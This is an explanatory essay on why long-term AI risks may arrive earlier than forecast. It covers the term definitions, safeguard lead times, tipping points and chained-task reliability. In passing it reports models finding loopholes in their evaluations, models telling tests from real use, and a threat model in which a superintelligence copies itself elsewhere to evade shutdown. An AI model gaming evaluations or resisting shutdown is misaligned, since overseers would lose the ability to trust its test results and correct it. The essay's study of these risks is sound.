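# The "medium term becomes the present" argument: why tipping points can bring long-term AI risks forward

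## What near-term, medium-term and long-term mean in debates about AI

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by time. Near-term risks come from systems already in use or close to it, such as a hiring program that discriminates or a self-driving car that crashes. Long-term risks come from far more advanced systems, above all machines that match or exceed human intelligence in all areas. These labels affect which risks get attention, because researchers, funders and governments have limited time and money, and many of them take "long-term" to mean "not yet". According to the "medium term becomes the present" argument, however, long-term risks can become current ones with little notice. Whether this objection works depends a good deal on what the labels mean, and people have used them to mean several different things.

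### Presentists and futurists

Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divided AI experts into two factions, presentists and futurists, in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Presentists want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists want it to go to long-term AI that could transform the world. Baum offered this as a generalization, and some people hold both views.

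Some of the hostility between presentists and futurists comes from the field's history. I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, two early AI researchers, predicted that machines would soon think at a human level. The predictions failed, the field entered a quiet period known as AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow systems that work in a single domain. Many avoided the subject of human-level machines for fear of losing their respectability. Presentism therefore began partly as a reasonable suspicion of such forecasts. In the 2010s deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, produced useful products and also made the more ambitious predictions seem more plausible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then led people to take the futurists seriously, and a backlash followed. Baum uses Kate Crawford to represent the presentists. Crawford, a Microsoft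 researcher, wrote in 2016 that worry about superintelligent machines distracted people from the discrimination already present in working algorithms.

The two factions also have different reasons for their focus. Some futurists simply want to build general intelligence. Others argue from ethics that if every life counts equally, and far more people may live in the future than live now, then a technology that could change the course of history deserves attention even if it is improbable and centuries away. Presentists' reasons are mostly practical. Nobody can test a speculative system, and existing systems are already doing harm.

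### The case for waiting

At a San Francisco conference, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). But the same article reports that he expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years, and that he suggested a basic income or payments to people who study.

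The comparison contains two claims. The first is that sentient AI is far off. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported Ng's view that it might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it came at all. The second is about whether early work is useful. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes a 2015 version in which Ng asked how anyone could work productively on overpopulation on a planet where nobody has set foot. The second claim is harder to answer, because someone who thinks early work is guesswork may think so just as firmly if a new forecast puts sentient AI twenty years away instead of two hundred.

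Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to use survey data to settle how far away superintelligence is. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, asked 193 of its fellows in March 2016 when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts regard AI as a threat to humanity.

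The survey supports much less than that. The answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 3000. The question was about superintelligence, a higher bar than human-level intelligence, and did not mention danger. Dafoe and Russell (2016) made the same point about danger in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that Stuart Russell himself, a computer scientist who had long warned about advanced AI, had answered "more than 25 years". They also argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

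The two sides were closer on dates than their tone suggests. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) presented the opinion of two futurists who expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to. They wanted to start work on safeguards anyway, because they thought adequate ones would probably need several decades of research and coordination. In their view, a predicted date means little until someone compares it with the time this work would take.

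### Six meanings of one word

Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, lists six things that can make AI "long-term". Date is only one of them, though it is probably the one most people would name. On all six, medium-term AI falls somewhere between near-term and long-term AI.

| Dimension | Near-term AI | Long-term AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | earliest years | latest years |
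| Feasibility | feasible already | hardest to achieve |
| Certainty | clearly possible to build | most speculative |
| Capability | least capable | most capable |
| Impact | mildest effect on the society of its time | most extreme effect |
| Urgency | arguably the most urgent | least urgent |

The rows of the table often go together, but they don't have to, and it is easy to infer one from another without noticing. An AI vastly more capable than today's may not be far off, and even if it is, work on it may still be urgent. Baum's example is the B-52H, a bomber from the 1960s that the US Air Force plans to keep flying through the 2050s. If engineers fitted it with today's algorithms, those could still be running three decades from now. That AI would be near-term by feasibility but would stay in use for a very long time.

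The opposite case, in which "long-term" AI arrives soon, matters more here, and Baum's definitions allow it. He defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers are building along a clear path, with no major research breakthrough required. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI is whatever falls in between. He uses feasibility to define near-term AI and capability to define long-term AI, without setting a date for either. Baum notes that long-term AI could appear within 25 years if the early estimates in surveys of AI researchers are right, though he doubts that the respondents, or anyone else, are experts on this question. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopted the same three definitions.

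The boundaries between these categories are imprecise. Baum concedes that there is no exact point at which the path to a system becomes clear enough for it to count as near-term. He also considered defining long-term AI by its large and transformative effects, but decided against it partly because the AI of 2020 arguably already had such effects.

The labels also depend on when they are applied. Baum ties his to the vantage point of 2019 and 2020 and warns that their contents can shift over time. A system that needs a breakthrough is medium-term AI until somebody makes the breakthrough, and then it is near-term AI. Etzioni's 25-year horizon also moves, ending in 2041 if counted from 2016 and in 2051 if counted from 2026. A machine that an expert has always expected in 2045 has therefore moved from beyond the foreseeable horizon to inside it, even though the forecast has not changed.

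Baum's medium-term AI hypothesis is that there is an intermediate period in which AI and the social issues around it are important by both presentist and futurist standards. If the hypothesis is false, the medium term is a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists to care about and too insignificant for futurists.

### Capabilities, impacts and the links between the camps

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI ethics and policy at Oxford and Cambridge, thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" did more harm than good. They found writers who mixed criteria within a single definition, defining "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI is. They proposed four separate scales for capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. The split between capabilities and impacts is the most useful part, because a system and its effects on society arrive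 at different times.

Algorithms that help decide who gets a loan already exist, but if one entrenches a disadvantage that families pass on, its effects may last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers who treat the two scales as one would neglect such cases, where present systems have lasting and perhaps irreversible consequences. A present capability can also have hardly any present impact, because a laboratory may demonstrate it years before people use it widely.

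Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, went further and called the division a mistake because the two sets of issues are connected. The research directions, policies and collaborations chosen now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so futurists have reason to care about the present. Presentists, in turn, could use the futurists' forecasting and contingency planning. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore asked each side to take the other's work seriously, but didn't ask either to give up its priorities.

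Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, explain how near-term issues can affect long-term ones. Surveillance, job automation and military uses of AI are nominally near-term issues, but their effects are likely to grow as capabilities do, and a society that handles them badly may be more vulnerable when more advanced systems appear. Stix and Maas also consider a stronger version of Ng's worry, that future AI or the political setting may be so different that research and policy work done now will turn out to be irrelevant, in which case it would be better to wait. They answer that such work may keep its value longer than people assume, and that AI policy becomes harder to change as framings and interests become entrenched. This is plausible for policy, but it gives less reason to expect that a safety technique designed for one kind of system will carry over to the next.

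The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes the dilemma named after David Collingridge. A technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed, and by then it is often too late to change them. To address this, the paper proposes studying the next 5 to 15 years, which are close enough to current trends for people to prepare and far enough away that the outcome is still open. This approach works to the extent that current trends hold for 15 years.

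Calls for a truce had limited success. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday while AI posed risks today. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to the complaint that long-term risks are speculative, but it does not address Ng's doubt about whether early work achieves anything.

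By then the factions had mostly changed their names, to AI ethics (present harms) and AI safety (advanced systems and catastrophe), although the old and new labels match only loosely. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The camps are less separate than this makes them seem, though, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. Any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, so many of these papers are probably just specialized.

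### Four kinds of change

Some of this disagreement is about values, which no measurement will settle, but a large part is about how AI will progress. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that someone who expects "very fast and/or discontinuous progress" in the next few years has much more reason to prepare now than someone who expects slow and gradual progress. Fast progress and discontinuous progress are different things, and people often mix them up with two others.

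**Fast progress** is a high rate of change, whatever the rate was before. A train travelling at a steady 300 kilometres per hour is very fast, but its passengers can still look up their arrival time in a timetable.

**Acceleration** is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. Suppose a crew lays 100 metres of road a day until a second crew joins, and together they lay 200 metres a day from then on. When the second crew arrives, the road is as long as everyone expected, but it will now be finished sooner.

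A **discontinuity** is a jump above the past trend, measured by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose a woman who saves $1,000 a year inherits $20,000. Her savings jump by 20 years' worth in a day, but if she then goes back to saving $1,000 a year, her progress has not accelerated.

In AI, a threshold is a level of capability, cost or reliability at which an effect that was negligible becomes large. A **tipping point** is a threshold past which a change sustains itself and is hard to reverse. When a bath fills at a steady rate, the floor stays dry until the water reaches the rim. The rim is a threshold but not a tipping point, because turning off the tap stops the flood. Someone leaning back on the hind legs of a chair can recover up to a certain angle, but beyond that tipping point the chair falls with no further push, however slowly the person was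 leaning. Writers on AI often have something more specific in mind. Skeptic, for instance, describes a fear that AI will reach a tipping point of intelligence beyond which people cannot stop it from destroying them. But a change in an economy or an arms race could also sustain itself and resist reversal while people remained in charge of every machine.

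## The argument that long-term risks can arrive early

Anyone who sets a risk aside as long-term is relying on a date, whether or not they name one. The "medium term becomes the present" argument is about what happens if that date turns out to be too late. The phrase is only a label, and different writers have supplied different parts of the argument. Put together, they come to this:

1. People call a risk long-term because they forecast that the AI behind it is many years away.
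2. That AI, or its harmful effects, may arrive earlier than they forecast.
3. An adequate safeguard takes years to put in place.
4. So people who wait until the risk is present may have too little time left to put the safeguard in place.

The first premise, about how people talk, is mostly accurate. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) complained about critics who wanted to treat existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction, as a distant concern and talk about immediate risks instead. Baum's definition of "long-term", however, sets no date, so the label in his sense gives no reason to wait.

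*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, supports the second premise by pointing out that science does not always follow linear, predictable trends and that a breakthrough can bring a large improvement in a short time. Progress can also be slower than forecast, as it was with Good's and Minsky's predictions. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The second premise is therefore easy to accept as a possibility, but it is harder to decide whether early arrival is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

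The third premise is truer of some safeguards than of others. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues note, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two writers on the far future, similarly say that some solutions "need to be started well in advance", in a passage that *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) quotes in order to criticize. But a company can move faster than a parliament. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. However, a developer can't add safeguards to a competitor's products or to a model that anyone can already download.

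In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was then moving from Google to the AI company Anthropic, raises this conclusion as a worry about his own plan. He recommends starting with near-term harms, because people find them plausible and policies that address them could later be extended to worse ones. He concedes that this fails if only days or weeks separate the first generally capable model from a superhuman one, because by the time people had reacted to the first harms, it would be too late. He thinks such a "fast takeoff" is unlikely.

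### Four ways a date can move

A risk can arrive early in at least four ways, which arguments about "sudden" AI often fail to distinguish. A fast takeoff is a rather extreme one.

Sometimes a risk arrives early without any change in the pace of AI progress, because forecasters misjudged how capable AI had to be to pose it. They may have assumed that an AI would need to be able to run a whole company before it could do serious damage, when it only needed to be able to write a convincing email.

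The trend can also speed up, perhaps because developers get more money or better tools, and then every later milestone arrives sooner. Or progress can jump, which also brings later milestones closer, even if progress then returns to its old rate.

Finally, a smooth trend can cross a threshold. Carlini's main worry about phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into handing over money or a password, is an example. The most effective kind is spear phishing, where the attacker researches the victim and poses as a friend or a boss. This takes a person hours or days, perhaps hundreds of dollars of work, so criminals save it for valuable targets. Carlini reckons that language models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. Suppose, using invented figures, that an automated attempt costs $200 and brings in $10 on average, so nobody bothers. If the cost keeps falling at Carlini's rate, it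 drops below $10 after about two years, and it becomes profitable to attack almost everyone. Although the cost fell steadily, a police force that only counted attacks would have seen very few and then a sudden surge.

The term "discontinuity" refers only to a jump in progress, and the argument doesn't require one. Even if AI progress never jumped, long-term risks could arrive early because forecasts could be wrong, trends could speed up, or steady trends could cross thresholds.

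### A safeguard that takes three years

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today, a certain risk begins once it can do one-month tasks (about 167 working hours), and an adequate safeguard takes three years to build. The time horizon would have to double about 7.4 times to reach the point where the risk begins.

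If each doubling takes 207 days, the risk arrives in about 4.2 years, more than a year after the safeguard is ready. At 89 days per doubling, it arrives in about 1.8 years, and the safeguard is more than a year late. For the safeguard to be ready in time, each doubling must take at least about 148 days.

Both doubling times come from measurements of real models, but the example only illustrates the argument. Nobody knows that any particular risk begins at one-month tasks or that its safeguard would take three years. With the same invented risk and safeguard, each of the four ways can make people late:

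| What happens | When the risk arrives | When the safeguard is ready |
|---|---|---|
| The time horizon doubles every 207 days, as forecast | 4.2 years | 14 months early |
| The forecast was wrong: 20-hour tasks are enough to cause the harm | 2.4 years | 7 months late |
| The trend speeds up to a doubling every 89 days | 1.8 years | 14 months late |
| Progress jumps from 1-hour to 8-hour tasks overnight, then continues as before | 2.5 years | 6 months late |
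| The trend holds and crosses the threshold on time, but nobody starts work until they see harm | 4.2 years | 3 years late |

In the last row, everyone who forecast the time horizon got it right. People were late because they were waiting for visible harm, and none appeared for 50 months.

### Early rules and late evidence

Under the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easier to control when it is young, but its effects are also harder to predict. People who try to control it early will often target the wrong problems, so even if long-term risks can arrive early, it doesn't follow that people should act as early as possible.

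This may already have happened with AI. Some current rules set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, and these determine what its developer must do about risk. Developers have since learned to get much better results by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make the thresholds less effective, since a model could stay below them and still become considerably more capable.

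The University of Cambridge paper that recommended looking 5 to 15 years ahead points out that people took algorithmic bias and data privacy seriously only after well-publicized mistakes, such as racial bias in software that rated candidates for parole. The paper argues that fixing problems afterwards becomes less feasible as AI spreads into more important systems. Its "sweet spot" of 5 to 15 years is a sensible compromise, but using it requires forecasting which problems will arise in that period. If AI can do one-month tasks in 1.8 years, a researcher who expected this to take ten may be studying the right problem but will have about eight years less than planned to work on it.

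It seems better to choose early measures whose value doesn't depend much on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Several governments have begun to require or encourage incident reports, whistleblower protection and published safety information, all of which would be useful whether those capabilities came in 2027 or 2047. A company can also decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and some of the measures in them are conditional in this way. A conditional promise burdens a company little if the capability never comes, but it works only if someone notices when the capability does come.

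The difficulty of noticing risks underlies what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench useless or harmful rules if they act on thin evidence, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, with the added difficulty that developers may already have replaced the models a careful study describes by the time its evidence is available.

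Several things delay the evidence. Tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. In one study that the report cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes good results harder to trust. Developers also often keep their training data and the results of their own tests private.

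The developers who added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 had not shown that their models would help a novice build a weapon. They acted because they could not rule this out. A company can fairly easily loosen safeguards on its own product if they prove unnecessary. The case for acting early is weaker for a law or treaty that would be hard to undo.

### The complaint about present harms

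Many critics object less to claims about when long-term risks will arrive than to the attention those risks receive. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of doomsday does damage in two ways. First, the picture of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and excludes other communities.

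Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, say they take long-term risks seriously but object to one way of calculating them. If funders multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, they will always rank harms to people alive today lower, however bad those harms are. The position paper notes that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said in November 2025 that nobody needs an AI that kills everyone in ten years to know that AI is already killing people, through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power.

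Loi and colleagues have a fair point about that calculation, but the argument for early arrival doesn't depend on it. If dangerous AI might appear within a few years, most of the people at risk are already alive, and nobody has to count future generations to care about the risk. Loi and colleagues also object that talk of superintelligence treats its arrival as inevitable, but the argument requires only that someone could build it before anyone is ready.

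Price, a philosopher, and Connelly, a historian who then ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to *Nature* directly. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their more interesting reply concerns the consequences of being wrong, and uses two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room tests many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a failing heart is much worse than running an unnecessary test. A criminal court accepts some mistaken acquittals in order to avoid mistaken convictions. In both cases, people decide which mistake to risk by comparing the harm each would do.

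Price and Connelly use the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of getting this wrong. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that cold could make the rubber seals fail. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

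By that standard hardly any worry about extinction is improbable enough to ignore. The reply therefore justifies looking into almost any imaginable catastrophe, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend. Price and Connelly also admit that the Challenger engineers were warning about a machine they had helped design, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that worries the experts.

Experiments can partly test whether worry about long-term risks crowds out concern about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of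 causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the third experiment.

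This is decent evidence about newspaper readers, but AlgorithmWatch's complaint is about funders and ministers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open the effects on political agendas, research money and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers some evidence on politicians. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He is only one governor, but the complaint would predict the reverse. The paper does acknowledge some real trade-offs. Someone worried about biased software may want to spend money on cleaning the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce that risk.

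### Waiting for signs

People who would rather wait often assume that there would be warning signs before a serious danger. *Humanity in the Age of AI* uses this assumption to argue that people should lower their estimate of the chance of a near-term catastrophe, because after 60 years of speculation nobody has seen AI repeatedly improve itself or strategically work against its makers' goals.

How far people should lower their estimate of a risk when they see no signs of it depends on whether they would have expected signs by now. Suppose someone gives the risk a 20% chance of being real. If a real risk would have had only a 10% chance of staying hidden this long, seeing nothing should cut their estimate to about 2%. If it would have a 90% chance of staying hidden until AI reached some threshold, seeing nothing should cut their estimate only to about 18%.

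There were also some signs of risk. In February 2026, two months after that paper appeared, Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. But they added that the systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that models had been finding loopholes in their evaluations more often.

A related hope is that people will have plenty of chances to stop. Asked in 2016 about AI wiping out humanity, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wondered whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he too was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.) Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on humans for energy and chips until the whole economy could run without people, so humans could change their minds at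 many milestones before then.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that the milestones after superintelligence are unreliable, because a system that much cleverer than people could copy itself elsewhere or make shutting it down too harmful. It considers the moment before anyone builds such a system more promising. But people would have to recognize that moment, which is hard when new abilities sometimes surprise even developers, and agree to stop. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023. That is weak evidence of how labs would act in a real emergency, since nobody had demonstrated a specific danger at the time.

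Even when people recognize a milestone, they need time to act on it. In the example of the three-year safeguard, AI passes through two-hour, four-hour and eight-hour tasks on its way to one-month tasks, and each of these milestones is a chance to stop and think. At 89 days per doubling, people have about three months at each milestone before AI reaches the next.

### False alarms

Warnings that come to nothing also have a downside. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly coherent text, and held back the full version in case people misused it. Carlini, then at Google, went to an OpenAI dinner on the subject to argue that this caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed nobody, so he was right, but he now says he was "right for the wrong reasons". The model was not capable enough to do damage, and the people who worried about what later models like it might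 do had been right to worry.

An outsider who remembers only that OpenAI raised an alarm and nothing happened will be harder to convince the next time. Something similar happened to the whole field during the AI winter. The emergency room is a misleading comparison because a doctor who orders a hundred unnecessary heart tests can still order another, while the public can stop listening to warnings. Anyone weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed danger should therefore include the loss of trust.

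One remedy is to warn in a way that a harmless outcome doesn't refute. OpenAI tried this, to some extent, with GPT-2. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview from the day of the GPT-2 announcement, three OpenAI staff explained their thinking. Jack Clark compared the approach to a lawn mower company opening its advertising by admitting that the mower sometimes drips oil. Amanda Askell said that explaining their reasons let people follow the decision even if they disagreed with it. Miles Brundage wanted to establish a norm that labs think about misuse before they publish. On this account, holding GPT-2 back was partly practice for a model that would matter more, and the best time to practice is when little is at stake. The announcement still sounded like an alarm to many people, including Carlini, and one case can't show how much such an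 episode damages credibility.

### The objection from a gradual world

In the same interview, Brundage made a deeper objection to dividing AI risks into short-term and long-term. He called the distinction "super overblown" and admitted that he had helped to spread it. He argued that much the same companies and governments matter to both, and possibly the same policies, such as building connections between labs and managing access to computing power. He also thought the distinction rested on an overconfident belief that AI would not be a big deal until it suddenly became a huge one. In his view, the evidence by 2019 increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world".

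If he was right, the most dramatic version of the argument for early arrival is wrong, and long-term risks will not arrive on a particular day. People would meet weaker systems before stronger ones and learn from their mistakes, so Carlini's plan of starting with near-term harms would have a good chance of working. This is a serious reason to doubt that waiting leaves too little time.

But progress can be fast even when it is gradual. Suppose there are no jumps, and the three-year safeguard has to be ready by the time AI can do one-month tasks. If the time horizon doubles every 207 days, people have to start work when AI can do tasks of about four hours, and by then they may well be paying attention. If it doubles every 89 days, they have to start when AI can do tasks of about two minutes. At that stage, a warning about month-long tasks would sound much as the warning about GPT-2 sounded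 to Carlini.

People may also watch a gradual change and do nothing. Carlini describes a future in which takeoff is slow and the near-term harms all appear as predicted. When far more dangerous models arrive, the courts are still debating who is liable and lawmakers are still working out how to support people who have lost their jobs. He does not dismiss this possibility, because political change is harder than technical change.

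Brundage thought that gradual progress in the laboratory could still have sudden effects outside it. He told 80,000 Hours that people should consider how fast and in what quantity a system can do things, as well as what it can do. Once a developer has trained a model, copies are easy to make, and GPT-2 could already write far faster than any person. Small improvements to a model may therefore matter little until one of them makes it worth running a million copies.

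## How steady improvement can produce abrupt effects

Whether a million copies of a model are worth running depends on what each copy costs and how often it finishes the job. Both can improve steadily for years with little visible effect and then suddenly matter a great deal. The same can happen with a last bottleneck, where a single human-only step holds up a process that machines could otherwise run, or with overhang, where a model already has an ability that nobody has worked out how to use. All four mechanisms rest on assumptions, some of which fail in practice.

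### Chained steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and any mistake ruins it. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50, assuming its accuracy is constant and errors are independent. Raising its accuracy from 95% to 99%, a gain of only four percentage points on a test of single steps, raises its success rate on the whole task from about 8% to about 61%.

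| Accuracy per step | Success on 50 steps | Success if the system repairs four errors in five | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 36% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 61% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99% | 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025), in which the length is ln(0.5) divided by ln(p). Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so task length can keep growing exponentially while the gains in accuracy shrink.

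The rise is steep but not instantaneous. If errors start at 10% per step and halve every year, the success rate on the 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and then 73% over four years. Anyone who tested the whole task once a year would see the change coming.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words, then fed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But after 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones, so p^50 overestimates their chance of completing 50 steps without an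 error. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier errors in this way.

If a system can notice and repair its errors, p^50 underestimates its success rate. A system that repairs four in five of its errors does as well at 95% accuracy as it would at 99% without repair. Repair also makes success less sensitive to accuracy. At that rate of repair, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% increases success on 50 steps from 61% to 90%, a much smaller gain than without repair. The abrupt change may come instead from an improvement in repair, which can raise the success rate as much in a month as years of work on accuracy.

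METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared failed attempts by GPT-4 and a later model in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. They still struggled when they had no clear feedback on whether they were succeeding, as one would expect, since a system can't correct an error it can't detect.

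In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took repair to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small language model, discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, such as a wrong format, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. The system completed the whole run without an error.

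If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, this procedure picks it with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With 95% accuracy (p) and a lead of two votes (k), it is right 99.7% of the time at each step, and a 50-step task would succeed about 87% of the time. But voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. In the two-answer case, voting makes errors more likely if accuracy is below 50%. Someone must also divide the task into small steps beforehand, which is easy for a puzzle with a known solution and much harder for running a company.

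Measurements of real tasks fit the simple chain only roughly. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. Its 50% time horizon would then be a half-life, and its 80% time horizon would be about a third as long. METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so success declines more gradually with task length than a single chain predicts.

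One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Another is that some tasks are easier than others of the same length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the two cannot be told apart using METR's success curves, though repeated runs of the same task can help. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data suggests that for five leading models the chance of failure may even rise during a task. However, this result depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and it was less clear in a later version of the data.

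If tasks differ in this way, the average score over many of them will rise smoothly even when success on each one rises steeply. A risk that depends on one particular task could then arrive abruptly without a noticeable change in the average.

The newest models still do worse on long chains of steps. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test in which models write code that runs 3D worlds, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about four-fifths lower on one kind of task when the task had 13 steps than when it had only a few.

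### The last bottleneck

Suppose a process has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour and an AI a minute. Automating five steps makes the process about twice as fast, and automating nine makes it about nine times as fast. Automating all ten makes it 60 times as fast, because no step still needs a person.

Quality can have bottlenecks too. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, production depends on several essential activities, and doing one of them badly lowers the value of all the others.

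Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole American economy. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so that even an infinite amount of some tasks would leave total output finite. In their simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income isn't a literal forecast, but even in this extreme case growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they describe as heroic their use of ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated in each year.

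The mechanism fails if a firm can get around the bottleneck. In the ten-step process, a firm could hire ten people to do the last step in parallel, and the gains would come earlier and more gradually. Or the last step may turn out to be several smaller ones that AI takes over one at a time. A firm under pressure from competitors might also drop the human step because it is slow. The process would then speed up suddenly before any AI could do that step well, which is probably worse than waiting or hiring.

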